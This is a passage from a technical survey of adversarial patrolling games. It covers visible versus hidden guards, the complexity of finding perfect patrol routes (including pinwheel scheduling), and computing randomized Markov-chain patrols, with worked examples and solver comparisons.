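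The guard in the lobby cannot make her returns independent in this way. When the attacker sees her leave, he learns where she is and that she will soon be either in another wing or wasting time at the base. On Lin's perimeter, the patroller who has just passed will not come back, and the next one set out according to a separate draw. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas suggest that this partly explains why their results differ from Lin's. Another reason is that Lin's model uses continuous time, so an attacker who checks that nobody is present gains only an instant on the perimeter, compared with a whole period in the lobby, where the attack may last only two.

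A site with enough staff to send a stream of guards along a fixed route can therefore put them in uniform without making attacks easier. A uniform may help the attacker if a single guard has to keep returning to the same places.

### Whether uniforms keep attackers away

Many guards wear uniforms even though these may make attacks harder to stop. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas think the likely explanation is deterrence, since a visible guard may persuade people not to attack at all. Their game leaves this out because the attacker always attacks eventually. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* lets the attacker wait forever, but he has no reason to if he loses nothing by being caught.

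A uniform can be worthwhile even if it deters few attackers. With ten locations and two-period attacks, 90% of attacks succeed against the unseen patroller and 97.4% against the visible one. The visible patroller intercepts about a quarter as many attacks, but this adds few successful attacks because neither patroller intercepts many. If the plain-clothes patrol deters nobody, the uniform reduces successful attacks once it deters about 8% of attackers. For a whole city, the benefit is smaller if the deterred attackers attack somewhere else.

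The deterrence argument depends on what the attackers knew beforehand. If an attacker already knows the patrol plan, the uniform only shows him when the guard is away, so he has less reason to be afraid. A 10% chance of being caught deters him only if the penalty is at least nine times the target's value, and a 2.6% chance only if it is at least 37 times. A uniform can deter only people who did not know about the patrol or had underestimated it. A sign at the entrance saying that plain-clothes guards patrol the building might deter some of the same people, if they believed it, without showing them when the guard had left.

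## How much protection is possible when the attacker sees every move

An attacker who sees every move can strike just as the patroller leaves a target. She is certain to stop him only if she returns before the attack is complete. If a fixed route returns to every target in time, the attacker gains nothing by watching it or even learning it in advance, so the first step is to check whether the site has such a route. If it has none, a random patrol cannot guarantee protection either, because every route it might produce would have to stop every attack, and no route does. Scores in this section are interception probabilities, and all targets are worth the same.

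### Routes that stop every attack

In Kůr and colleagues' star, three targets surround a central hall, and the patroller can visit one target every 2 time units. Repeating the order 1–2–3 stops every attack if all attacks take 6 units. Repeating 1–2–1–3 stops every attack if attacks on targets 1, 2 and 3 take 4, 8 and 8 units respectively. At the hall, she has to remember which target comes next.

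A target with attack duration *d* needs at least 2/*d* of her visits. These shares add up to 1 in both cases (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4). No route can work if the total is more than 1, but a smaller total does not guarantee that a route exists. For example, if the attacks take 4, 6 and 1,000 units, the shares add up to only 0.835. Target 1 needs at least one of every two consecutive visits, and target 2 needs at least one of every three. Whenever she visits target 3, she must therefore visit target 1 just before and just after, which makes three visits in a row without target 2. No fixed route can protect this star, even though target 3 rarely needs a visit.

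On most sites the travel times between targets differ, and finding a route becomes a variant of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The patroller has to meet a time limit for each target instead of minimizing the total distance. She may also have to visit some targets several times per round, and nobody knows in advance how many visits each will need.

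Basilico and colleagues wrote a solver that builds the route one target at a time and backtracks when it gets stuck. Before adding a target, it checks whether the patroller could still reach each of the others in time by the shortest path. In one of their examples, the route starts at target 14 and the solver considers target 18 next. Continuing to target 6 and then back to the start would take at least 16 turns in all, but an attack on target 6 takes only 14 turns, so the solver rules out target 18. With checks like this, it solved about 90% of test cases with about 500 targets, in about 10 seconds each.

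### How hard the search can be

These test results are weak evidence about the worst case, which computational complexity theory studies. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it contains much more.

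Basilico and colleagues stated that finding a perfect fixed route is NP-complete. It is certainly NP-hard. If a site has *n* targets and every attack takes *n* moves, a perfect route has to be a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard. To place the problem in NP, they relied on a theorem that if any perfect route exists, there is one whose round lasts no longer than the longest attack. The route itself would then be a short proof that one exists.

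That theorem is false. Ho and Ouaknine (2014), in *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete*, give a site where the shortest round has 11 moves, although the theorem would allow at most 10. Five targets, each one move from all the others, make a simpler counterexample. Attacks take four periods at A and B, and six at C, D and E. The patroller can stop every attack by repeating

A C B D A E B C A D B E.

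The guard has no spare visits, so she must return to A exactly every four periods and to C exactly every six. Every round therefore takes at least 12 periods, twice the longest attack. Basilico and colleagues' solver would miss this route because it rejects any route that visits every target and returns to its start without meeting all the time limits. This route does so within eight periods.

Rounds can be far longer than this. Ho and Ouaknine describe a chain of blocks in which the first block has 2 parallel branches, the next 3, then 5, and so on through the prime numbers. On each trip the patroller takes one branch of every block, and the time limits force her to take each block's branches in turn. Ten blocks have only 129 branches in total, but the route repeats only after 6,469,693,230 trips.

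A long route may still have a short description, such as "take the branches in turn," so these examples do not show how hard the problem is. Ho and Ouaknine proved that it is PSPACE-complete even for a single patroller. They start from a logic puzzle in which someone must keep setting a row of switches forever, so that each setting fits the one before. The direction in which the patroller passes through a group of targets represents the position of a switch. The time limits force her to carry the settings over correctly from one lap to the next, so she has a perfect route only if the puzzle has a solution.

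The two papers' claims conflict even though their assumptions differ slightly. Ho and Ouaknine assume that a trip takes equally long in both directions and that no detour is quicker than the direct trip. Basilico and colleagues allow one-way connections and measure trips in single moves. Their model includes Ho and Ouaknine's as a special case, once extra nodes split the long trips into single moves. The number of extra nodes stays manageable because Ho and Ouaknine's proof needs only moderately long trips. The NP-completeness claim could therefore be true only if NP and PSPACE were the same class.

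Accepting slightly imperfect protection does not make the problem easy. Suppose again that a site has *n* places, all of them targets, and every attack takes *n* periods. If the site has no Hamiltonian cycle, then of any two *n*-period stretches that start one period apart, at least one misses a target. If neither did, the patroller would visit all *n* targets and then return immediately to the first, which would complete a Hamiltonian cycle. An attacker who chooses between the two starting times by a coin toss and picks a target at random therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(2*n*). So the best interception probability is either 1 or at most 1 − 1/(2*n*), and telling these cases apart is as hard as deciding whether the cycle exists. With 20 targets, the gap may be as small as 2.5 percentage points. Klaška, Kučera and Řehák (2020), in *Adversarial Patrolling with Drones*, state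 that finding a patrol within 1/(2*n*) of the best is NP-hard.

*Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that, for any site, finds a patrol as close to the best as the planner wants. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the size of the site, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Sites where every target is one move away

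A security officer who can switch from any video feed to any other has no travel times. She only has to choose one feed per period so that she checks each target *i* at least once in every *d*ᵢ periods, where *d*ᵢ is the number of periods an attack there takes. This is the pinwheel scheduling problem, which computer scientists have studied since 1989 for tasks such as receiving satellite transmissions at a ground station. The star is also a pinwheel problem, with the guard making one visit every 2 time units.

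The density of a pinwheel problem is the sum of all the 1/*d*ᵢ, which is the minimum share of periods that the targets need. If it exceeds 1, there is no perfect route. Chan and Chin conjectured in 1993 that a density of 5/6 or less guarantees a perfect route, and Kawamura (2026) proved this in *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling*. No higher threshold would work for all sites, because durations of 2, 3 and any third number never allow a perfect route (for example, the star with attacks of 4, 6 and 1,000 units), and their density approaches 5/6 as the third number grows.

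The main step in Kawamura's proof is to merge the two targets with the longest attacks into one imaginary target, whose duration is half the shorter of the two. If the patroller has a route for the merged problem, she can follow it and alternate between the two real targets each time the route reaches the imaginary one. Suppose attacks on A, B, C and D take 3, 5, 7 and 9 periods, which gives a density of 0.79. Merging C and D gives an imaginary target X with a duration of 3.5, which rounds down to 3. The loop A X B protects the merged targets, so A C B A D B protects the real ones. Repeated merging and rounding reduced the conjecture to 25,592,972 cases with durations of at most 21. Kawamura eliminated the redundant cases, which left 676,225, and a computer found a route for each.

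Some sites have a perfect route even at densities above 5/6. Kawamura gives a short proof that one exists at any density up to 1 if the attack durations take only one or two different values. In *A Simple Computer-Assisted Proof of the 5/6-Bound*, Fujiwara, Gutowski and colleagues (2026) proved that the threshold rises to 17/20 if every attack takes at least four periods. They also showed that for *n* targets with a density of at most 5/6, some perfect route repeats after fewer than 4 × 2ⁿ periods, which is 4,096 for ten targets.

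| Attack durations | Is there a perfect route? |
|---|---|
| Density above 1 | Never |
| Density at most 5/6 | Always |
| Density at most 17/20, every attack at least 4 periods | Always |
| Density at most 1, no more than two different durations | Always |
| Anything else | Depends on the durations |

Durations of 3, 4, 5 and 8 fall in the last row, with a density of 0.91. The patroller can stop every attack by repeating A B C A D B A C, but no route would work if any one of the four attacks were one period shorter.

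Three papers from 2026 established that telling such cases apart is hard in general. *NP-Hardness and a PTAS for the Pinwheel Problem* (Kleinberg and Mishra, 2026) gave the first proof that pinwheel scheduling is NP-hard. That proof uses enormous durations, so the problem could still be easy for ordinary ones. *Dense Pinwheel Packing Is Strongly NP-Complete* (Kobayashi, Lin and Swernofsky, 2026) ruled this out, unless all of NP is easy, with a proof first found by the language model GPT-5.5. *Pinwheel Scheduling is PSPACE-Complete* (Fotakis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proved that the full problem is as hard as any in PSPACE.

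The hardness that Fotakis and colleagues proved appears at densities just below 1. At exactly 1, the patroller has to visit each target at perfectly regular intervals, so a list of first visits is enough to check a route, and the problem is in NP. Below 1, the intervals can vary, and a route may have no short description. But the hardness proof also needs enormous durations, and nobody knows whether the problem is PSPACE-complete without them. Ho and Ouaknine proved that moderate durations are enough when travel times matter, so the layout of a site may add to the difficulty.

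Kleinberg and Mishra also found that an approximate answer is easier to compute. For any fixed margin, such as 10%, their algorithm either proves that no perfect route exists or finds a route that would be perfect if every attack took 10% longer. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of targets, but it includes a constant that becomes extremely large as the margin shrinks, so the result does not yet help planners.

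### The best patrol when no route is perfect

Density also limits what a random patrol can achieve. Suppose a patrol stops every attack with probability at least *V*. Then in any *d*ᵢ successive periods it must visit target *i* with probability at least *V*, so on average it visits that target at least *V*/*d*ᵢ times per period. The patroller can make only one visit per period, so these averages cannot add up to more than 1, and

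*V* ≤ 1 / (1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*ₙ).

The interception probability is at most 1 divided by the density. Brázdil and colleagues proved this bound for any layout in which every place is a target. If all attacks take *m* periods, the bound becomes *m*/*n*, which is also the limit when the attacker cannot see the patroller.

With four targets, all one move apart, and attacks that take two periods, the density is 2 and the bound is 1/2. A guard who visits the targets in a fixed loop returns to each one only every four periods, so an attack on the target she has just left always succeeds. If she instead picks one of the four at random each period, she misses a given target in both periods of an attack with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so she stops 7/16 of attacks.

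She can do better by splitting the targets into two pairs, A with B and C with D. She visits the pairs alternately and tosses a coin each time to choose a target within the pair. During any two-period attack, she visits the attacked target's pair exactly once and picks that target with probability 1/2.

| Patrol of four targets | Share of two-period attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Fixed loop | 0 |
| Independent random picks | 7/16 |
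| Alternate pairs, random pick within each | 1/2 |

No patrol can stop more than half of attacks, even if the attacker never sees the guard. In this example, being watched does not reduce the protection the guard can provide. The same is true whenever all the targets are connected to each other and their number is a multiple of the attack duration *d*. The guard divides the targets into *d* equal groups, visits the groups in turn and picks a target at random within each.

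With three targets and two-period attacks, the targets do not divide evenly into two groups. Brázdil and colleagues handle such cases by decomposition, but they use it differently from Alpern and colleagues. An unseen patroller can choose one part of the site and stay there for a whole shift, but a visible one has to choose again every period because the attacker would otherwise notice which part she had left unguarded.

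Suppose the three targets are split into two parts, one containing A and B and the other containing only C. A and B take turns, switching every period even when the guard is at C. In each period, she goes with probability *v* to whichever of A and B has its turn, and otherwise to C. A's turn comes up once during a two-period attack, so she stops an attack on A with probability *v*, and the same holds for B. She misses C in both periods with probability *v*², so she stops an attack on C with probability 1 − *v*². These probabilities of stopping an attack are equal at *v* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and Brázdil and colleagues report that no patrol does better. This is less than the upper bound of 2/3, which an unseen patroller can reach by touring the three targets from a random start.

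The same method gives the following results for other numbers of targets and two-period attacks.

| Targets | Independent random picks | Best patrol when seen | Best patrol when unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.360 | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When the length of a longer attack does not divide the number of targets evenly, the method splits off the remainder repeatedly, much as Euclid's algorithm does to find a greatest common divisor. Brázdil and colleagues conjecture that the result is always optimal when all attacks take equally long. The amount of computation depends on the number of splits rather than the number of targets. In one test with about 710 quadrillion targets, a computer found the probabilities in a fraction of a second, and the patrol came within 0.00001 of the upper bound. The method's main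 limitation is that every target must be one move from every other, which suits a guard watching video feeds but not one on foot. *Synthesizing Efficient Solutions for Patrolling Problems in the Internet Environment* (2018) takes the same approach to Internet security.

Some sites can lose a few connections without losing protection. The guard of four targets moves only between the two pairs, so four rooms in a ring would be just as well protected. With six targets and two-period attacks, she must be able to go from each target in one group of three to every target in the other, which takes nine connections. An unseen patroller could also stop a third of attacks on these six targets, but she would need only the six connections of a ring. Brázdil and colleagues proved that if the attack duration divides the number of targets, protection falls below the upper bound whenever any required connection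 is missing. Deciding whether a given site has all the required connections is easy for two-period attacks but NP-complete for any longer duration.

Decomposition also works when attacks take different times. Suppose attacks on A and B take two periods and attacks on C, D and E take three. The density is 2, so the guard can stop at most half of the attacks. She reaches this limit by keeping two rotas, A–B and C–D–E, that both advance every period, and tossing a coin each period to decide which to follow. Each target's turn comes up exactly once during an attack on it, and she follows its rota in that period with probability 1/2. Picking one of the five targets uniformly at random each period would stop only 9/25 of attacks on A or B.

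This example refutes an argument that Basilico and colleagues had used to show that every site has a best patrol. They claimed that the patroller never needs to know more than some fixed number of her most recent locations. But if the coin sends her to A and B ten times in a row, she cannot work out from her last ten locations which of C, D and E is due next. Remembering the last hundred would not be enough either, because the coin will sooner or later produce a longer run.

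Brázdil and colleagues gave a different proof that a best patrol exists on every site. They take a sequence of patrols whose results approach the best possible. After any given series of moves, each patrol assigns a probability to every next move. They drop some patrols from the sequence so that each of these probabilities converges to a limit, and the limits define a new patrol. If the new patrol fell short of the best possible result, some attack would exploit the weakness, and it would come within a limited time except with negligible probability. Over that time, the later patrols in the sequence behave almost exactly like the new one, so the same attack would do well against them too. This contradicts the assumption that their results approach the best possible.

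It follows that if random patrols can come arbitrarily close to stopping every attack on a site, some fixed route stops them all. The proof does not show what the best patrol looks like, and Brázdil and colleagues could not determine whether finite memory is always enough to carry it out.

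## Computing random patrols that depend only on the current location

A guard on a location-only patrol needs one list of probabilities for each place. In the lobby, for instance, she might go to the east wing with probability 0.5, go to the west wing with probability 0.3 and stay with probability 0.2, however she reached the lobby. Such a process is a Markov chain, and according to *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, random patrols typically take this form. A computer can quickly measure how well a given patrol works, but finding the best one is much harder. The attacker still sees every move. Scores are interception probabilities unless stated otherwise.

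### Measuring a given patrol

Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that a patroller at *i* goes to *j* next, and let *f*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that she first reaches *j* after exactly *k* moves. Then

*f*₁(*i*, *j*) = *p*(*i*, *j*),

*f*ₖ₊₁(*i*, *j*) = sum over all *x* ≠ *j* of *p*(*i*, *x*) × *f*ₖ(*x*, *j*).

The second line says that to arrive for the first time on move *k* + 1, she must first go to some other place *x* and then take exactly *k* moves from there. If an attack on *j* takes *d* periods, the chance that she reaches *j* in time is

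*C*(*i*, *j*) = *f*₁(*i*, *j*) + *f*₂(*i*, *j*) + … + *f*_d(*i*, *j*).

Only the guard's first arrival at the target counts, because otherwise an attack during which she visits it twice would be counted twice. The attacker finds the pair with the lowest *C*(*i*, *j*), waits until she is at *i*, and strikes *j*. If the targets differ in value, he instead picks the pair that maximizes the value of *j* × (1 − *C*(*i*, *j*)).

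In *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026) write the same recursion as matrix multiplication, which computers do very fast. With *n* places and attacks lasting *d* periods, it takes about *d* × *n*³ multiplications, or roughly 8 million for 75 places and 20 periods. Yang and colleagues extend the recursion to moves of different lengths by subtracting each move's travel time from the time remaining.

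### Three targets and two-period attacks

Suppose three targets are all one move apart and an attack takes two periods. As with four targets, a patroller who follows a fixed rotation does not stop any attacks.

Suppose that in each period she stays where she is with probability *s*, and otherwise moves to one of the other two targets, each with equal probability. By symmetry, the attacker has only two kinds of attack to compare.

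If the attacker strikes the target where the guard is, she can stop him by staying, with probability *s*, or by leaving and coming straight back, with probability (1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*)/2. The total probability that she stops him is (1 + *s*²)/2.

If the attacker strikes one of the other targets, the guard goes there on her first move with probability (1 − *s*)/2. If she does not, she has the same chance of going there on her second move, wherever she is by then. She therefore misses him both times with probability ((1 + *s*)/2)², and stops him with probability 1 − ((1 + *s*)/2)².

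| Probability of staying | Attack on her current target | Attack on another target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Staying more often protects the current target at the expense of the others. The patroller is equally likely to stop an attack on the current target and on any other target when she stays with probability *s* = 1/3, which means she picks each of the three targets with equal probability wherever she is. She then stops 5/9 of attacks.

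### Searching over all the probabilities at once

A real site has no such symmetry, so the planner has to choose a separate probability for every possible move. Basilico and colleagues formulate this choice as a mathematical program, which consists of unknowns, constraints on them and a quantity to maximize.

The main unknowns are the move probabilities *p*(*i*, *j*). They must be at least 0, add up to 1 for each *i*, and be 0 where no edge joins two places. A second set of unknowns tracks attacks that she has not yet stopped. For each target *t*, let *g*ₖ(*i*, *y*) be the probability that a patroller who starts at *i* is at *y* after *k* moves without having visited *t*. Then

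*g*ₖ(*i*, *y*) = sum over all *x* ≠ *t* of *g*ₖ₋₁(*i*, *x*) × *p*(*x*, *y*).

Adding up *g* over all places other than *t* at the end of the attack gives the chance that she has missed it, which is 1 − *C*(*i*, *t*). The last unknown is *u*, the target value that the patroller can be sure of keeping on average. The program maximizes *u*, subject to

*u* ≤ (value of all targets) − (value of *t*) × (1 − *C*(*i*, *t*))

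for every target *t* and every place *i* where she might be when the attack begins.

The formula for *g*ₖ multiplies one unknown by another, so the program is bilinear. If every constraint were linear, a computer could reliably find the best patrol even on a large site. Bilinearity also means that mixing two good patrols can produce a bad one. For example, if attacks on the three targets take three periods, always rotating clockwise or always rotating counterclockwise stops every attack. A patroller who averages the two by tossing a coin before each move stops only 3/4 of attacks on the target she is leaving.

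The program also grows quickly because it needs a separate *g* for every combination of target, pair of places and period of the attack. With 75 places, eight targets and 20-period attacks, it has about 900,000 unknowns. Basilico and colleagues remove about half of them by ignoring a patroller once she is too far from the target to arrive in time.

### Making the program smaller

Basilico and colleagues also remove choices that cannot help either player. The patroller has no reason to visit a place that is not on any shortest path between two targets, or to wait at a place that is not a target. The attacker has no reason to strike one end of a corridor while the patroller is in the middle. He does better to wait until she is at the far end, because she then has to pass through the middle to reach him and is less likely to arrive in time.

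Basilico and colleagues then merge moves, so that a walk along a corridor can become a single move that takes several periods. This removes the places in between from the program. But a patroller who has started such a walk cannot turn back, so an attacker who sees her set off knows where she is going. They therefore distinguish two kinds of merging. In the first, they merge moves only when doing so gives the attacker no better options, so the best patrol is as good as before. In the second, they require only that the patroller could still reach every target in time from wherever she may be, which produces smaller programs but can make the patrol worse.

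These steps help more on a line than on a loop. On a line, most of the attacker's sensible options involve the two ends, so many others can be ruled out. Few can be ruled out on a loop because it has no ends.

| Layout | Attacker's options removed, on average | Largest site, lossless merging | Largest site, lossy merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 95% | 200 places, 100 targets | not needed |
| Loop | 41% | 44 places, 13 targets | 84 places, 42 targets |
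| Building map | 58% | 75 places, about 8 targets | 166 places, about 17 targets |

In their summary, Basilico and colleagues give limits of 15 and 30 targets for building maps, but their detailed results are for maps where 10% of the places are targets. Their computer had 4 GB of memory, and on the building maps the computations ran out of memory rather than time.

When the two sides value the targets differently, Basilico and colleagues take each possible attack in turn, which multiplies the running time by roughly the number of attacks that remain after the reductions.

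### How good the resulting patrols were

Basilico and colleagues tested the quality of location-only patrols on sites with 40 to 75 places, each site having some fixed route that stops every attack. They made the attacks as short as they could without ruling out such a route, and chose cases in which a patroller would need to remember more than her current location to follow it. Location-only patrols computed without loss kept at least 99% of the total target value, and those computed with lossy merging kept about 86%.

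These percentages overstate the protection, because an attacker can take only one target. On a site with seven equal targets, a patroller who stops no attacks still keeps six of them, which is also 86% of the value. Keeping 99% means losing 7% of one target's value on average, so she stops 93% of attacks. The lossless result is therefore good, but the lossy one may mean very little protection.

Basilico and colleagues also found that computing a location-only patrol for these sites took far longer than finding the perfect route with their fixed-route solver. This is another reason to look for a fixed route first.

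In 2012, Vorobeychik and colleagues compared their method with an earlier version of this program, using one-period attacks and an attacker with unlimited patience. Their method produced significantly better patrols on small sites, and they suggested that the older program contains unnecessary constraints. Such constraints can do harm. Suppose rooms A and B are worth 1 each and are joined by a door, while room C is worth 0.1 and opens only into A. A guard who tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and never enters C, limits the expected damage to 1/2. But the program has a constraint for an attack on B while she is in C. That attack would always succeed, so the constraint keeps *u* low for every patrol, including those that never enter C. The program then rates all patrols equally, and the solver may return any of them.

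Basilico and colleagues noticed part of this problem. If the computed patrol never visits the place where the attacker is supposedly waiting to see the guard, they discard it and solve the program again for smaller sets of targets. This repair does not help if the solver happens to return a patrol that sends the guard into C.

They also state that when all places are one move apart, the patroller gains nothing by using her history or even her current location, so she could draw every move from the same fixed probabilities. This is true for one-period attacks, since the best probabilities for the next period are the same wherever she is, but it is false for longer attacks. The guard of four targets who alternates between two pairs does better than any fixed probabilities, and she only needs to know where she is now. On three targets, fixed probabilities achieve at most 5/9, but a patroller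 can reach the maximum of 0.618 by never staying put and returning to the target she has just come from with probability 0.618. *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries*, an earlier version of the work, makes the weaker remark that a patroller who ignores her location performs well only on fully connected sites.

### An attacker who would rather not wait

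If the attacker discounts later successes, he has to decide in every period whether to strike or wait. Vorobeychik and colleagues describe this decision with one number for each place. Let *v*(*i*) be the attacker's expected payoff when he sees the patroller at *i*, *U*(*j*) the value of target *j*, and γ his discount factor. For one-period attacks, the program minimizes the sum of all the *v*(*i*), subject to

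*v*(*i*) ≥ (1 − *p*(*i*, *j*)) × *U*(*j*) for every target *j*,

*v*(*i*) ≥ γ × (sum over all *j* of *p*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)).

The first line covers an immediate attack on each target, and the second covers waiting for one period. Because the program minimizes every *v*(*i*), each one equals the payoff of the attacker's best option.

Suppose rooms A and B are worth 1 each and lie on opposite sides of a hall that is worth nothing. The guard starts in the hall. An attack on either room is certain to succeed while she is in the other, so *v* is 1 in both rooms. Suppose that in the hall she stays with probability *h* and otherwise goes to either room with equal probability. An immediate attack is worth (1 + *h*)/2 to the attacker. Waiting to attack until she enters a room is worth γ(1 − *h*)/(1 − γ*h*).

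With γ = 0.5, the guard should never stay in the hall, which makes both options worth 1/2 to the attacker. With γ = 0.95, the same patrol would give him 0.95, because he would wait one period for her to enter a room. Her best choice is then to stay in the hall with probability 0.70, which makes both options worth 0.85. Against this more patient attacker, she spends most of her time in the hall, where she can still reach either room.

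When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and an attack takes one period, the guard cannot improve on the best location-only patrol by remembering earlier locations. Vorobeychik and colleagues draw this result from a general theorem about games of this kind. For longer attacks, their later paper replaces *p*(*i*, *j*) with first-arrival probabilities, and the theorem no longer applies. On sites with ten targets and three-period attacks, a location-only patrol held the attacker's payoff to 0.52 and took 0.3 seconds to compute. Letting the guard's next move depend on her last three locations lowered the payoff to 0.47 but took 22 minutes.

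The program still multiplies unknowns in the constraint for waiting, so Vorobeychik and colleagues offer an approximation that allows only certain probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each move and each allowed probability, a yes-or-no variable records whether the patroller makes that move with that probability. A new unknown *w* can then replace the product of a yes-or-no variable *y* and a payoff *v*, with linear constraints that force *w* to equal *v* if *y* is 1 and 0 if *y* is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers for such programs can find a provably optimal patrol, but only among patrols that use the allowed probabilities.

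In the example with the hall and γ = 0.95, steps of 0.1 raise the attacker's payoff from 0.850 to 0.884, because the guard cannot go to each room with probability 0.15. Steps of 0.05 remove almost all of this loss. On simulated sites with 5 to 50 targets, Vorobeychik and colleagues found that steps finer than 0.1 made little difference.

A third version is a non-linear program with extra yes-or-no variables that identify the target the attacker chooses. All three gave similar payoffs on rings of up to nine targets, but their speeds differed greatly. With nine targets, the third version took nearly 300 seconds and the approximation less than two. The approximation reached its practical limit at around 50 targets, while the plain non-linear program solved sites with 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds. These solving times do not show whether one guard can protect that many targets.

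The plain program works only if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. If the patroller also incurs a penalty for each move, her total penalty depends on when the attacker strikes, so the program has to represent his decision explicitly. A yes-or-no variable for each place records whether he waits or attacks when he sees her there.

### Solutions that only look like the best

A solver for non-linear programs usually starts from an initial guess and improves it in small steps until no small change helps. The result may be only a local optimum, which is better than all similar patrols but worse than some very different one. SNOPT, the solver that Basilico and colleagues used, works this way. Their patrols are "optimal" in the sense that simplifying the site did not make them worse, but the solver could not rule out a better location-only patrol.

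The example with three targets and three-period attacks shows how a search can stall. Suppose the search starts from the patrol that always moves, choosing each of the other two targets with probability 1/2. This patrol stops 3/4 of attacks. If the patroller instead moves clockwise with probability *q* and counterclockwise otherwise, she stops 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) of attacks, which is 0.7501 at *q* = 0.51 and 1 at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. The slope is zero at *q* = 1/2, so a solver that uses only slopes may stop there, even though the point is a saddle rather than a local optimum. Starting at *q* = 0.6 would avoid this problem, which is why planners run such solvers from several starting points.

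A much more serious failure appeared when Vorobeychik and colleagues let the defender of a 20-target site decide which connections to build. Each connection cost 0.02, and the defender wanted to minimize the attacker's payoff plus the total building cost. They solved the non-linear program with two solvers, IPOPT and KNITRO.

| Method | Attacker's payoff | Building costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
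| Mixed-integer approximation | 0.82 | 0.45 | 1.27 |
| Non-linear program, KNITRO | 0.77 | 3.14 | 3.91 |
| Non-linear program, IPOPT | 0.78 | 7.35 | 8.13 |

IPOPT built about 370 connections on average, nearly every possible one, while the approximation built about 23. A single connection leading out of each target would add only 0.40 to the defender's total, and the attacker can never gain more than 1, so the defender could have achieved a total of at most about 1.4 with almost no planning. KNITRO had the advantage of four restarts but stalled in 5% to 10% of cases.

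The attacker's payoff alone would make the non-linear program look slightly better than the approximation. The failure becomes obvious only in comparison with another method or a simple bound. For patrols on a fixed graph, the three methods agree, which is reassuring, but they were compared only on rings with at most nine targets. Vorobeychik and colleagues had no second method to check the answer at 1,000 targets.

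### Randomized tours and biased walks

A planner can avoid this search by starting from a sensible route and adding a controlled amount of randomness. Yang and colleagues proposed three such methods for their game in which the attacker chooses how long to stay. Each method uses a single number to set the balance between efficiency and unpredictability.

The first is a randomized tour. The patroller follows a short tour of all the locations, but visits each one only with probability α and otherwise skips to the next. With α = 1 she follows the tour exactly. With α = 0.5 she visits each location once every two rounds on average, and with α = 0.1 once every ten. Skipping locations shortens each round, so the average time between visits is usually less than two or ten times the length of the full tour.

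The second method uses a random walk biased toward nearby locations. With a bias of 2, for example, a location one time unit away is twice as likely to be chosen as one two units away. Such a walk may leave some location unvisited for a very long time, so Yang and colleagues simulate it until it has reached every location, and keep only the connection by which it first arrived at each one. These connections form a tree. The patroller walks around the tree, using each connection at most twice, and then they generate a new one. She therefore visits every location in every round, in an order that keeps changing. Unlike the randomized tour, this is not strictly a location-only patrol, because she has to remember the rest of the round.

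In the third method, the patroller tracks how much an attacker could have collected at each location since her last visit, and uses those amounts to choose her next move at random.

Whether randomness is worth the lost efficiency depends on how long an attack takes, as the three-target site shows. The last column gives the average number of moves the guard needs to reach a randomly chosen target. If that target is the one she is at, the average counts the moves she takes to return to it.

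| Patrol of three targets | Two-period attacks stopped | Three-period attacks stopped | Average moves to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rotate, skipping half the stops | 0.47 | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| Go to either other target | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| Pick any of the three | 0.56 | 0.70 | 3 |

Skipping stops helps if the attacker can exploit the full rotation and hurts otherwise. For two-period attacks on this site, more skipping is always better, and as skipping increases, the tour gradually becomes a free choice among the three targets.

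Yang and colleagues compared their methods with two standard location-only patrols, one designed to move around the site as quickly as possible and the other to be as random as possible. On simulated sites with 30 locations, the most random patrol generally did worse than all three of their methods. The fast patrol did about as well as their methods if the attacker collected the same amount in every period and had limited or no sight of the patroller. If the amount per period grew the longer the attacker stayed, the fast patrol could do much worse. With a penalty of 600 for being caught, the attacker gained 344 against the fast patrol and only 0.46 against the third new method.

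Part of this advantage comes from tuning. For each attacker, Yang and colleagues generated eight to ten schedules with different amounts of randomness and kept the best one, while the two standard patrols had no such setting to adjust. Still, trying ten values of one number is far easier than optimizing thousands of probabilities. Beyond 100 locations, their computer ran out of memory when computing the fast patrol, but the randomized tour and the tree method still worked well.

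The fast patrol minimizes the Kemeny constant, the average in the last column of the table. In general, this average gives more weight to places the patroller visits more often. It is a poor guide to the worst case, because rotation has the lowest Kemeny constant of the four patrols but stops no two-period attacks. John and colleagues treat the Kemeny constant, the worst-case capture probability and the unpredictability of return times as three separate measures.

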